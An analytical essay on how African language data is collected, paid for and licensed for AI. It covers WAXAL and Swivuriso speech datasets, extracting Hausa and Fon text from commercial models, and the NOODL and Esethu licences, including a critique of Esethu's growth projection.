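Ife Adebara, a Nigerian computational linguist, describes a different loss in *AI and Language Data Flaring in Africa*, a 2025 policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Oil companies flare natural gas, burning it off at the well, when they have no pipeline to carry it away. According to Marivate's summary, Adebara applies the term to African language material that already exists but is wasted through neglect, poor digitisation and underuse. Clement Odoje of the University of Ibadan had used the same metaphor in *Data Flaring* (2022), which proposed radio stations as a remedy for the data shortage.

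The flaring argument and the complaint about extraction blame different people, though they are sometimes confused. If a Yoruba radio archive rots in a storeroom, the station, the state and the universities have failed to preserve it, and no foreign company has taken anything. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) likewise traces the shortage of data to policies that favoured foreign languages, and finds that AI models perform reasonably well in only a few African languages.

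The remedies can also conflict. If a university digitises 10,000 hours of speech from that archive and puts it online under an open licence, it ends the waste but also gives every large AI company the recordings for free. If it keeps the recordings behind a contract, it can bargain with those companies, but a student in Ibadan may not get access. Marivate favours building fewer datasets, each checked carefully and owned by the community it serves, even if that slows research.

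The Hub has adopted some of this thinking. It wants local ownership and control, and says the value created should go mainly to Africans, according to Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*. Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026) reports that the Hub's LINGUA Africa programme chose 26 projects to fund in August 2026. They cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages and are tied to uses in health, farming and justice. Because the projects are paid and have a planned use, they address two of the critics' objections. Whether they address the third, about control, depends on the terms on which each project releases its data.

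### Models that African researchers reuse

Defenders of open research reply that firms give away models that cost far more to build than the data Masakhane gives away. An African researcher who wants a Hausa or Igbo system can fine-tune one of these models, training it further on a small specialised dataset, instead of starting from scratch.

Meta's XLM-R, released in 2019, was trained on text in 100 languages, only a few of them African. Jesujoba Alabi and colleagues trained it further on African text to make AfroXLMR, which Adjovi and colleagues note beats general multilingual models on African languages. The MAFAND-MT team similarly adapted M2M-100, an earlier translation model from Meta, and considerably improved its news translation with only a few thousand sentence pairs per language, too few to train a good system from scratch. Starting from Meta's model made the volunteers' sentences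 much more useful, and the added training made the model work for African news.

NLLB-200 has also reached people who aren't researchers, including Wikipedia editors, who can use it to draft translations of articles. This helps with the shortage that Masakhane's founders described.

But the exchange is unequal in two ways. First, the firm chooses which languages to include. XLM-R left out Fon, so researchers working on Fon get much less from it than those working on Hausa. Second, Meta released NLLB-200 under a licence that forbids commercial use, so a start-up in Lagos can't build a paid product on it, even though Meta can build one on MasakhaNER. Meta could have allowed commercial use, as it did with Omnilingual ASR.

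The comparison with development costs is also misleading for the division test. Meta spent a great deal on these models, but giving away a copy of a model or of a Masakhane dataset costs almost nothing. The test depends on how much each side gains from the other's release, which neither side has measured.

### Getting Hausa and Fon back out of commercial models

OpenAI and Google don't release their leading models, so researchers can only pay to send them questions. Adjovi and colleagues tested whether African communities could recover useful text that way. They wrote 150 prompts for Hausa and 150 for Fon, which they call Fongbe. Hausa has at least 80 million speakers, and Fon has about two million. The prompts asked for folktales, recipes, definitions and conversations at a clinic, among other things, and some set strict rules, such as using no French. The researchers sent every prompt once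 to GPT-4o Mini and once to Gemini 2.5 Flash, making 600 requests in all.

They counted a reply as usable if it was at least 20 words or word fragments long and a language-identification program classified it as being in the right language.

| | GPT-4o Mini, Hausa | GPT-4o Mini, Fon | Gemini, Hausa | Gemini, Fon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies long enough | 100% | 100% | 72% | 35% |
| Replies in the right language | 100% | 53% | 89% | 63% |
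| Usable words per request | 154.6 | 57.2 | 25.0 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o Mini produced 23,192 usable words of Hausa and 8,574 of Fon for less than ten cents, or about $3 per million words. No human translator could come near that price. For Fon, strict rules raised the share of GPT-4o Mini's replies in the right language to 88 per cent.

Adjovi and colleagues suspect that Gemini did badly because it had trained on less text in these languages. But they capped replies at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and Gemini 2.5 Flash normally generates hidden reasoning that counts towards such a cap. It may have reached the cap before it got to the answer, in which case the performance gap would be weak evidence about either company's training data.

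"Usable" is also a low standard. No Hausa or Fon speaker checked the text. In Fon, accent marks show tone, and tone changes meaning, so *kó* is "harvest" and *kò* is "build". The researchers found that GPT-4o Mini nearly always wrote accents, but they didn't measure how often it chose the right ones. A system trained on this text would learn any mistakes in it. The Dendi translations in 2020 showed the risk of trusting automatic scores for languages that the evaluators don't speak.

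The researchers estimate that $10 would buy a substantial collection. The estimate assumes that a hundred times as many prompts would keep producing new material rather than the same folktales in slightly different words. Newer models probably write better Fon than these two, which date from 2024 and 2025, but a Fon speaker would still have to check the text, and Marivate says the field lacks speakers with the time and training to do that.

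OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden customers to use its output to develop competing models. A Nigerian company that trained its own Hausa chatbot on that output could therefore break its contract, whereas OpenAI could train on MasakhaNER and would only have to credit the volunteers by name.

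## WAXAL: speech data paid for by Google and owned by African institutions

Masakhane's early volunteers worked for credit rather than money. Google, by contrast, funded WAXAL from the start, paying African universities and companies to record speech in 27 African languages. Those institutions kept ownership of the recordings, which came out under the open licence CC BY 4.0, so OpenAI, Meta and a student in Kampala can all use them on the same terms.

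### Describing a thousand pictures

A speech recognition system learns to turn speech into text from recordings paired with transcripts. These are scarce for most African languages, and many are readings of religious texts, which sound little like ordinary conversation. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's partners gathered better data between January 2021 and March 2024. Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and Digital Umuganda in Rwanda recorded everyday speech. The two universities and two companies, Media Trust and Loud and Clear, recorded voice actors in studios.

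To record everyday speech, the partners showed people pictures and asked them to describe them in their own language. Asking them to read aloud would have excluded too many speakers. *Building an Ewe Language Dataset* (Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants in the Ewe recordings could not read Ewe.

The University of Ghana's share of the work is the best documented. Wiafe, Abdulai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Advancing automatic speech recognition for low-resource ghanaian languages*. The team took 8,000 images from websites such as Pinterest and kept 1,000 that Ghanaians would recognise. Speakers looked at a picture in an Android app and talked about it for 15 to 30 seconds. The app blocked recording when there was background noise and did not save clips with long pauses. Newcomers described ten pictures as a trial, and language experts admitted those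 who followed the rules in at least eight.

At least two people then checked each clip, and a third settled any disagreement. They accepted 97 per cent, which left 970,148 clips, or 5,384 hours, from 6,724 speakers of Akan, Ewe, Dagbani, Dagaare and Ikposo. Lecturers and students of these languages transcribed a random tenth, in batches of 240 clips that they had to finish within 48 hours. The team had to build its own keyboards for Ewe and Ikposo.

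WAXAL now contains about 14,100 hours of speech in 19 languages for speech recognition, and 2,340 of those hours have transcripts. A second annotator independently checked over 30 per cent of the transcripts, and the two versions differed in 4.8 per cent of characters. The dataset also includes 247 hours of studio recordings by 103 voice actors for building synthetic voices.

Older reports mostly give smaller totals. Google's launch announcement, *Introducing WAXAL* (February 2026), listed 21 languages, 11,000 hours of speech and 1,250 transcribed hours. A month later, *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) reported 1,846 transcribed hours. It also reported 565 studio hours, more than twice the current figure, and it is unclear why that number fell.

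### What the speakers earned

Diack and colleagues write that annotators earned well above the local hourly average, but they give no amounts and do not say whether the people who described the pictures were paid. Condia's *WAXAL to help AI speak vernacular* calls those people volunteers.

Wiafe and colleagues report that the project in Ghana paid speakers for each picture, through their mobile money accounts, and compensated even those who failed the ten-picture trial. They also say the speakers "volunteered", so "volunteer" seems to mean someone who chose to take part. The Ghanaian team didn't publish its rates, and there is no similar account of what speakers received in the other countries.

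Pay in two later projects suggests a plausible range for what WAXAL's speakers may have earned. The Kenyan speech collection *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) paid speakers 2,000 shillings ($16) for each accepted hour of audio. The Nigerian collection *NaijaS2ST* (2026) paid $15 for about 250 sentences, or about 6 cents each. WAXAL's average speaker in Ghana described 144 pictures, producing 48 minutes of audio.

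| | At the Kenyan rate | At the Nigerian rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average speaker in Ghana (144 pictures) | $13 | $9 |
| Speaker who described all 1,000 pictures | $89 | $60 |
| All WAXAL speakers together | $226,000 | $117,000 |

Hourly pay is harder to estimate. Wiafe and colleagues say that describing all 1,000 pictures took four to five hours. But 1,000 clips at the average length of 20 seconds contain 5.6 hours of talking, not counting time spent looking at pictures or repeating failed attempts. If the whole task took 15 hours, the Kenyan rate would be about $6 an hour and the Nigerian rate $4. Both are well above the $1.52 hourly minimum for a Nairobi receptionist in 2023. Most speakers therefore probably benefited, but not by much, because the app limited each of them to 1,000 pictures.

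The voice actors gave up more, because an advertiser could use a synthetic copy of an actor's voice instead of hiring the actor. Diack and colleagues used the studio recordings to train synthetic voices in Acholi, Kiswahili and Luganda, and the best of these scored between 0.83 and 0.85 for similarity to the actor, where 1 is a perfect match. The actors agreed to an open release, and Diack and colleagues believe the benefit to the community outweighs unforeseen risks. Whether the actors made a good bargain depends on their fee, which is also unpublished.

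### What an owner can still do

"All of this dataset does not belong to us," Abdoulaye Diack of Google Research said in TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages*. He said the data belonged to Google's partners and that Google had mostly provided "guidance and funding". Condia concludes that this arrangement prevents data colonialism and lets Africans keep the value of their voices.

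WAXAL's African partners own the data, but they have already given everyone else the most valuable rights to it. The CC BY 4.0 license allows commercial use in return for credit, and this permission is irrevocable. An owner can stop offering the files, but people who already have copies may keep using and sharing them.

| Power over the released recordings | Does the University of Ghana have it? |
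|---|---|
| Charge a company for using them | No |
| Refuse a particular company or purpose | No |
| Cancel the permission later | No |
| Demand credit, and sue a user who gives none | Yes, if it learns of the use |
| Sell them on other terms | Yes, but buyers can get them free |
| Choose different terms for new recordings | Yes |

If Google owned WAXAL and had released it under the same licence, the University of Ghana, Google and OpenAI could do almost exactly what they can do with it today.

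The last power in the table matters most because demand for African speech data is growing and the university now has an app, trained staff and contacts in dozens of communities. The university also publishes the Ghanaian recordings on its own page, *UGSpeechData*, so it doesn't depend on Google to distribute them.

Nine-tenths of those recordings still have no transcript. The university could transcribe more of them and charge for the new transcripts, but so could Google, which has more money and no duty under CC BY to share what it adds. Adding to the dataset is not hard. For *MGhana-ST* (2026), native speakers translated some of the Ewe recordings by ear, and annotators tagged sounds such as laughter and applause, which were not marked in the original dataset.

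Google did give up exclusive use of the data. When Sama labelled images for a client, the client could keep the labels from its competitors, but Google cannot keep WAXAL from OpenAI, Meta or a start-up in Accra. African developers benefit from that access, which comes from the licence rather than from African institutions' ownership of the data.

WAXAL's partners may have had other licensing options. Google was also the only funder of the *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026), a set of translated texts in Ghanaian languages. The volunteer group that made them chose a licence that forbids commercial use and asks companies to get in touch. Google evidently doesn't always require the data it funds to be free for commercial use, but outsiders haven't seen the contracts that determine whether WAXAL's partners could have insisted on the same terms.

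Some Ewe speakers may not have realised that a company could build a paid product from their voices. Diack and colleagues say that all participants consented to release for research under a permissive licence, but according to Wiafe and colleagues, the Ewe speakers were told that their recordings would serve "research purposes only". The university can license its own rights in the recordings, but CC BY does not waive the speakers' privacy rights, so a speaker might still have grounds for complaint. A clip about a market scene, with no name attached, would probably do little harm.

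### What the recordings add to large firms' models

Diack and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on WAXAL affects three speech recognition models. They fine-tuned each model separately for each language, then tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of word-level mistakes divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets four words wrong in a ten-word sentence scores 40 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent when a system's output includes many words that were not spoken.

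| Model | Developer | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | Google | 98% | 43% |
| Whisper-Large-v3 | OpenAI | 123% | 51% |
| MMS | Meta | 51% | 42% |

Before fine-tuning, Google's and OpenAI's models were useless in most of these languages. Whisper often transcribed speech in the wrong alphabet, and it turned one Malagasy recording into French text in which a woman introduces herself.

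Meta's model, MMS, gained less because it started from a better position. Meta had already trained it on recordings in more than 1,100 languages, many of them religious readings. The table also slightly understates its improvement. MMS could not handle Dagbani or Ikposo before fine-tuning, so only the second average includes them. On the 17 languages in both averages, its error rate fell from 51 to 40 per cent, though it rose slightly in Lingala.

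An error rate of 43 per cent is still poor. To measure how much meaning Gemma's transcripts preserved, the researchers had another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare them with the correct ones. They averaged 0.74 out of 1, and native speakers who rated 99 of the Akan and Amharic transcripts broadly agreed with Gemini's scores. In one Akan clip, women standing around became women at a shop, and a mistake of that size would be dangerous in a clinic, though harmless in a photo caption.

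The languages did not benefit equally either. All three models reached error rates between 19 and 27 per cent for Luganda, which had 46 hours of transcribed speech. Ikposo, an endangered language of Ghana and Togo, had 104 hours, but no model's error rate was below 75 per cent. Ikposo speakers contributed more than twice as much transcribed speech but got a much worse tool, perhaps because the models had previously been trained on little or no Ikposo.

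These experiments show that large firms could gain a great deal from WAXAL, but not that any has used it in a product. They also show the advantage of computing power. Google's team trained 192 models on some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. The Ghanaian researchers had about 900 hours of untranscribed Ewe speech that they wanted to train on but, according to Wiafe and colleagues, lacked the computers to do it.

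They still did well with the transcribed part. They adapted a small version of Whisper on rented chips and reached an error rate of 37 per cent in Ewe, compared with 42 to 47 per cent for the three models in Google's tests. This doesn't prove their model is better, because the two tests differ and some voices in the Ghanaian one had probably also appeared in training. But the owners of the data can clearly build something competitive with it.

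### African models and products

The largest known reuse of WAXAL is a set of more than 100 speech recognition models for its 19 languages, which anyone can download. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues describe how they built the models in *WaxalNet* (2026). Most of the team works at the African campus of Carnegie Mellon, an American university, and others work at LyngualLabs and a university in Abu Dhabi.

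They fine-tuned models from OpenAI and Meta on WAXAL and compared them with larger models that had not been trained on it. The best of the larger models that covered all 19 languages was a version of Meta's Omnilingual ASR with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had an average error rate of 52 per cent. A fine-tuned version of MMS with only 300 million parameters averaged 36 per cent, and the best fine-tuned model averaged 31.5 per cent. The best fine-tuned model's error rate in Luganda was 11 per cent, which is good enough for many practical uses.

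Small models are useful where computers are old and internet access is expensive. On a single thread of an ordinary processor, one of the compact models transcribed a minute of speech in about 15 seconds. The most accurate one needed four to five minutes and three times as much memory, and its average error rate was only 3.5 points lower. A rural clinic could run the compact model on a laptop without paying Google or OpenAI for each request.

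Olufemi and colleagues also trained one model on all 19 languages together. Its average error rate was only about a point higher than that of 19 separate models, so a small organisation could maintain a single system. However, fine-tuning made the models worse at transcribing people who read aloud, and in Lingala an unadapted Meta model still performed better. African researchers needed Meta's free models as well as WAXAL's free recordings, as they had with translation.

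There is less evidence of finished products. TechCabal reports that the Ghanaian recordings led to a chatbot that answers questions about maternal health in local languages, but doesn't say how many women use it. Diack told the site that WAXAL had been downloaded more than 4,000 times within days of its release, but that figure doesn't show how many of the downloads came from Africa.

The Ghanaian team has since recorded Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering, whose speech standard systems recognise poorly. It paid everyone involved, according to *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025). Siyavora and Diack call the result the first open dataset of its kind for Akan. Google gave $40,000 to a related project on non-standard speech, according to Ghana News Agency's *UG, Google, and UCL develop speech recognition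 technology for Ghanaian languages*. This is one of the few published sums in the collaboration.

In February 2026 Ghana's education minister announced that the government, Google and the University of Ghana would introduce teaching tools that recognise Twi, Ewe and Dagbani (Okine, 2026, *Google partners with Ghana to launch speech recognition and AI tools*). The tools may use the WAXAL recordings. If they work, millions of Ghanaian children could benefit, including many whose families contributed no recordings, and Google would gain a place in the country's schools.

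### African Next Voices and a different funder

The problem may be that the sponsor sells AI. African Next Voices can be used to partly test this, because its main funder is the Gates Foundation, a charity. By late 2025 the programme had produced 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, according to TechCabal. Teams in Kenya, Nigeria, Mali and South Africa took part.

The South African dataset, Swivuriso, contains about 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages, including isiZulu, Setswana and Tshivenda. In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting over 2,300 speakers, who each contributed about an hour. Some of the speech was read aloud, and some was unscripted answers to questions about farming, health and other topics. To keep out fraudsters, the project checked speakers' identity documents and faces. Meta added a gift to the foundation's grant, so a large technology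 firm helped pay for this dataset too.

Speakers signed contracts and were paid. The project set different rates for different languages, based on what each group needed to take part, but did not publish them, so it is impossible to say whether speakers were paid better under a charity than under Google.

The Swivuriso recordings work very well as training material. After fine-tuning on all seven languages, a version of Whisper had an error rate of 15 per cent, far below any model's average on WAXAL. One reason may be that Swivuriso has about 430 transcribed hours per language, compared with WAXAL's 123. In isiXhosa, the error rate fell from 40 per cent with 50 hours of training speech to 24 per cent with 250, but in Tshivenda it stopped falling at 150 hours.

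Swivuriso has the same CC BY licence as WAXAL, so Google and OpenAI can use it commercially without paying, just as Meta can. Changing the funder therefore did not change who may profit. Marivate and colleagues added a statement restricting uses such as voice cloning, but CC BY permits use for any purpose. A company that ignored the statement would probably not be breaking the licence, although privacy law might still stop it.

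The WAXAL paper says the team chose CC BY to make the data as useful as possible, but acknowledges that unrestricted openness can reinforce existing inequalities and that standard licences can undermine a community's ownership of its material. It mentions newer licences that give African users better terms or put fees back into local work. The team could adopt one of these for its next recordings, but it can't revoke the permission it has given for the first 3,000 hours.

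## Licences that charge outside firms: NOODL and Esethu

Two licences written by teams in Africa let most Africans use a dataset without paying and require many foreign companies to give something in return. The 2024 Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit such as money, equipment or joint work. The 2025 Esethu licence charges companies from outside Africa a fee that goes towards more recordings.

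### Equal terms for unequal users

The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, who designed NOODL with colleagues, make the main argument for such licences through a story based on their conversations with African researchers. Four friends spend months, and some of their own money, building a dataset of labelled text in 20 African languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, which sets no conditions. A global technology company soon uses it to build a translation tool and sells it at a price that African schools, town halls and start-ups can't afford. The friends have the same permission to use the dataset, but only the company has the computers, staff and money to do so quickly.

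Okorie and Omino compare this with a 2022 case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law could not make blind readers seek permission as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. Treating people equally can be unjust when their situations differ, so a fair licence should impose more conditions on users who have more resources.

The comparison works only in part. The court removed an obstacle for blind readers, but African developers already face almost no legal obstacles under CC0, so a licence can't remove many. They lack computers and money, and a tiered licence helps them only if it brings in either or slows down their rivals.

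The story is also weak as an account of harm, because a local start-up with the same data could sell a cheaper tool if the company charged schools too much. Tarkowski (2026) argues more convincingly in *noodl* that large firms combine local data with their own and get a good product to African users before local developers can finish theirs, so the local developers lose their market. That would be a loss on the control test even if the product served customers well. But neither account includes an example of a real product that had this effect, and the mostly African team behind WaxalNet used open recordings to build better models than the larger general ones it tested.

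Okorie and Omino had a precedent in the Kaitiakitanga licence of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that works with language data. Under the licence, the organisation is a guardian of the data, and benefits must go back to the community. The licence includes a warning that by simply making their data open source, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

Funders of African datasets typically require CC0 instead, according to Okorie, whom Tarkowski cites. One reason is that researchers can use CC0 datasets without tracking down contributors for permission, and combine them without comparing their terms. Another is that research bodies have promoted the most open licences for years. But Google and the Gates Foundation have both paid for datasets under CC BY. Okorie wants funders to let grant recipients choose the licence, but also found in workshops that many language researchers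 used open licences "without fully understanding them".

### The enclosure objection

Some advocates of open data objected that NOODL would enclose a commons, or fence off something that everyone could otherwise share. Tarkowski replies that it remains a standard licence with familiar conditions, and that the additional ones benefit the people who made the data. Tarkowski also quotes the policy researcher Paul Keller, who sees such experiments as efforts "to shore up the commons under adverse conditions". (The Mozilla Foundation, which supported NOODL's development, commissioned Tarkowski's report.)

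This does not fully answer the objection. Under NOODL, a user in a high-income country has to approach the dataset's owner and provide a benefit before using the data, and the owner can ask for more than the user can give. A student in Athens, unlike one in Kisumu, therefore cannot use the dataset straight away.

Large organisations may also find it easier to comply than small ones. If a team wanted to build a speech system for 50 languages, each with its own NOODL dataset, and each negotiation took 20 hours of staff time, the team would spend 1,000 hours negotiating before it could start training. Google could easily pay for that time, but a small non-profit in Portugal probably couldn't.

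Free software developers faced a similar problem when companies began to profit from shared code without giving anything back. They responded with stricter licences, as Tarkowski points out. One of these, the AGPL, requires anyone who runs a modified program as an online service to share the changes. Because this condition applies to everyone, the AGPL is a precedent for adding conditions but not for tiered terms.

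A better defence of tiered licences is that some communities would otherwise release nothing. A Namibian project translated more than 5,000 sentences between English and a dialect of Oshiwambo, but its team did not publish them because it could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for creating a new licence. Tiered licences widen access to data that would otherwise stay unpublished, but the objection to them is stronger when the data would have been released under CC BY.

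A language's speakers may also have different interests from the data community. Dholuo, also called Luo, has between four and five million speakers, and 59 of them recorded the first dataset released under NOODL. If a phone maker leaves Dholuo out because the terms are troublesome, millions of speakers go without a useful tool. If it agrees to pay, the contributors or projects that the dataset's owner chooses gain most directly.

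### NOODL clause by clause

Okorie's Data Science Law Lab and CIPIT, the research centre at Strathmore University, developed NOODL with a data science group in Pretoria. They launched it in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. The licence divides users by location.

Under NOODL, people and organisations in developing countries may use, change and share the data without paying. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* describes the typical recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, so a Kenyan doctoral student in Edinburgh might owe a benefit in return for using the data. Okorie and Omino instead refer to users "in or from" Africa, which would include the student.

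Users outside developing countries must provide a benefit before they use the data, even for non-commercial purposes. A German university has to offer something, just as Google does.

The dataset's owner sets the benefit, and may ask for money, access to computers, training, or a part in building the product. The licence contains no price list and no procedure for consulting the community. CIPIT and its partners supply a form, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, on which contributors can record who did what and agree on each person's percentage at the start. This could prevent disputes if the dataset earns money.

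NOODL's share-alike term requires anyone who releases a modified version of the data to use NOODL or a compatible licence. If a researcher in Kisumu corrects the transcripts and shares them, a company in California that uses the corrected version still owes a benefit. The researcher must also check whether a recipient is in a high-income country before sending the data, which makes it hard to put the corrected transcripts on an ordinary public download page.

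Share-alike may not cover a model trained on the data, which is the most valuable thing a company makes from it. The condition applies to material adapted in a way that needs the owner's permission, and it is disputed in copyright law whether a speech recognition model counts as an adaptation of the recordings it was trained on. If it doesn't, a company that has paid once does not have to share its model.

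*What happens after a breach.* The permission ends automatically, but a user who corrects the problem within 30 days gets it back.

Descriptions of the licence differ on whether an African company may sell what it builds at home. Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and other developing nations "cannot sell products or outputs" to members of their own community, only elsewhere. CIPIT describes the licence the same way, but Tarkowski examined the legal text and found no general restriction on commercial use. The difference matters because a Nairobi start-up's obvious customers for a Dholuo dictation app are Dholuo speakers. On Okorie and Omino's reading, the start-up would have more freedom under CC BY, which lets it sell anywhere. A cautious start-up would ask the owner for written permission, which a standard licence is meant to make unnecessary.

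### Fifty-one hours of Dholuo

A group of Dholuo speakers in western Kenya was the first community to use NOODL. According to Maseno University, Mozilla had chosen them for a pilot in which a community would help create its own licence. Lilian Wanzare of the university's AI centre led the work. Community representatives attended workshops on the available licences before choosing NOODL, so they had more say over the terms than contributors to most datasets.

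*DhoNam* (2025), from the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, describes a speech dataset of 26,091 clips totalling 51 hours. In October and November 2025, 59 adults recorded the clips on their smartphones by reading aloud sentences on subjects such as farming, health and robotics. Seven reviewers also worked on the project. The Mozilla Foundation and GIZ FAIR Forward, a German aid programme, supported it.

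CIPIT says the licence the centre applies requires users in high-income countries to provide a benefit before they start. In its description, the centre says only that they are "encouraged to establish partnerships". It lists examples, including translation tools, scholarships and support for community businesses, but gives no amount. According to Tarkowski, the licence requires users to provide whatever benefit the owner has indicated, so a company could argue that it owes nothing because the centre has indicated nothing definite.

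Other terms on the page are hard to reconcile. Users must agree not to reshare the dataset, although NOODL lets people in developing countries do so. The page lists training synthetic voices as an intended use but forbids models that imitate the speakers. A developer could perhaps comply with both terms by blending many voices, but it would be safer to ask first.

The centre would have trouble charging much even with clearer terms, because buyers have alternatives. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, though volunteers have validated only 30 of them. WAXAL also includes Dholuo. *AfriVoices-KE* contains about 3,000 hours in Dholuo and four other Kenyan languages, which shows how much new speech a well-funded team can collect.

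A company could also make its own recordings. AfriVoices-KE paid speakers $16 for each accepted hour, and at that rate 51 hours would cost about $820 in speakers' fees. Staff, software and checking would cost more than that, perhaps many times more, but the total would still limit what the company would pay the centre. A NOODL licence gives an owner more bargaining power if the data would be hard to replace, such as old recordings or speech in a language with few speakers.

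NOODL has spread a little since then. Tarkowski wrote in April 2026 that it applied to a single dataset, but Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) had already used it in January for a collection of more than 350 short clips from four radio stations in northern Uganda. The clips are in English so far, with Acholi, Lango and other languages to follow. Mozilla Data Collective, a dataset-sharing platform, also lists a NOODL collection of 2,154 lines of literary text translated into French from Mada, a language of Cameroon. All three datasets are small by the standards of AI training.

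### Why Chinese firms owe nothing

NOODL treats a country as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income. An earlier Creative Commons licence, whose text appears in ScanCode LicenseDB, used the same definition. The definition is easy to apply, but it exempts every company in mainland China.

The World Bank updates its list each July. Six countries moved up a group in 2026, but none into the high-income group, according to the Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026). China remained an upper-middle-income country, as UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Mapped* confirms. The list applies until the end of June 2027.

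A Chinese phone maker such as Transsion could therefore train a voice assistant on the Dholuo recordings without providing any benefit in return, while Google would have to provide one for the same use. Tarkowski, who is otherwise sympathetic to NOODL, argues that American and Chinese companies should face the same terms because AI development is concentrated in those two countries.

The gap may not close soon. People's Daily Online's *收入跃升背后* (2026) reports a wide debate in China over forecasts that the country is about to become a high-income economy. If the World Bank reclassified China in July 2027, NOODL would give Chinese users five years to comply before they became liable for infringement, so they could keep using the data until the middle of 2032, when today's recordings may be worth very little.

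The same line produces odd results elsewhere. *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (ACPE, 2026), a copy of the World Bank's list kept by an American pharmacy education accreditor, classes both Hong Kong and Seychelles as high-income. A company in Hong Kong therefore owes a benefit that a company across the border in Shenzhen does not. On a strict reading, a developer in Seychelles, an African country, also owes more than the Shenzhen company.

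An American company might avoid the charge by working through a subsidiary in Kenya or India. The rule on exporting data would stop the subsidiary from forwarding the recordings to California, but perhaps not from sending a model trained on them, if a model doesn't count as an adaptation. A test based on a company's worldwide revenue would apply the charge to Google and Transsion but not to the student in Athens. However, the owner would have to check who ultimately controlled each user, which is more work than looking up a country on a list.

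Okorie and Omino acknowledge that income and geography are only one way to divide users. During consultations on NOODL, people from Lelapa AI, a South African AI company, argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world instead, which they later did in their own licence.

### Esethu and its isiXhosa recordings

Lelapa AI wrote the Esethu licence with Way With Words, a transcription company, and researchers at the University of Pretoria. It lets anyone use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence, which requires them to credit the source and share any adaptations under the same terms. Commercial users must request a separate agreement and pay a fee, which the owners waive for African entities.

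Rajab and colleagues describe two ways for a company to qualify as African. It can be registered and have its headquarters in an African country, or it can operate elsewhere with Africans as its largest shareholders. The second rule covers a Nigerian-owned start-up in London. The first has no ownership requirement, so a subsidiary with its headquarters in Johannesburg and an American parent might qualify. The dataset's owners have some protection against this, because even an African company needs their agreement.

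The table shows how the two licences treat the same users.

| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan university | Free | Free |
| Nairobi start-up selling an app | No benefit owed, but right to sell at home unclear | Agreement needed, fee waived |
| Chinese phone maker | No benefit owed | Agreement and fee |
| German university | Benefit owed first | Free |
| American technology company | Benefit owed first | Agreement and fee |

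Esethu does better on two of the objections to NOODL, since it charges Chinese companies but not academics in rich countries. But it has to distinguish commercial from non-commercial use, and Okorie and Omino note that people often disagree about what "non-commercial" means. For example, a technology company's research laboratory could claim to be studying isiXhosa and later use what it learned in a product.

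The commercial agreement requires all proceeds to go towards more datasets in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, in other African languages. Speakers therefore benefit by being paid to make the next recordings, but those who made the first ones receive no share of the sales. This is a reasonable way to increase the amount of data, but it is less clear that the community gains. The community can't choose to spend the money on a school or a clinic, and every sale funds more data, for which foreign companies are the main paying customers.

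The first dataset under the licence contains ten hours of speech in isiXhosa, which has about 8 million native speakers in South Africa and about 11 million people who speak it as a second language. Four men and four women read articles from a government magazine aloud at home, mostly using laptops to record. Rajab and colleagues say the readers received a fair rate but don't publish the amount. Further training on the recordings reduced the word error rate of Meta's MMS model from 35.6 to 31.0 per cent. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

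### From 10 hours to 893

Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could increase the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in twelve months. They assume that monthly income starts at 1 per cent of what the first 10 hours cost to make and rises by 20 per cent a quarter, and that all of it pays for new recordings. They expect 700 speakers and work for four full-time transcribers by the end of the year.

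These assumptions don't produce that result. Suppose the first ten hours cost $10,000, or $1,000 an hour. (The paper gives no actual cost, and the conclusion is the same whatever it was.)

| Quarter | Income per month | Income in the quarter | New hours it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $300 | 0.30 |
| Second | $120 | $360 | 0.36 |
| Third | $144 | $432 | 0.43 |
| Fourth | $173 | $518 | 0.52 |
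| Whole year | | $1,610 | 1.6 |

The year's income is about 16 per cent of the dataset's original cost, enough to expand it from 10 hours to 11.6. At the same rate, the other 883 hours in the projection would cost $883,000, nearly 550 times the year's income.

Rajab and colleagues may have meant something different from what they wrote. The table shows where other readings lead.

| Assumption | Dataset after a year |
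|---|---|
| Income rises 20% a quarter, as written | 11.6 hours |
| Monthly income is a share of the cost of all data so far, and the share rises as written | 11.7 hours |
| Income rises 20% a month | 14 hours |
| New hours cost a tenth as much as the first ones | 26 hours |
| Income starts at 100% of the original cost a month, not 1% | 171 hours |

None of these comes close to 893. The projection would work if the 1 per cent were one customer's payment and about 550 customers signed up in the first month, or if fees were high enough to increase the dataset by about 45 per cent every month. Rajab and colleagues don't state a number of customers, so they may have assumed one of these, but neither is plausible for ten hours of speech.

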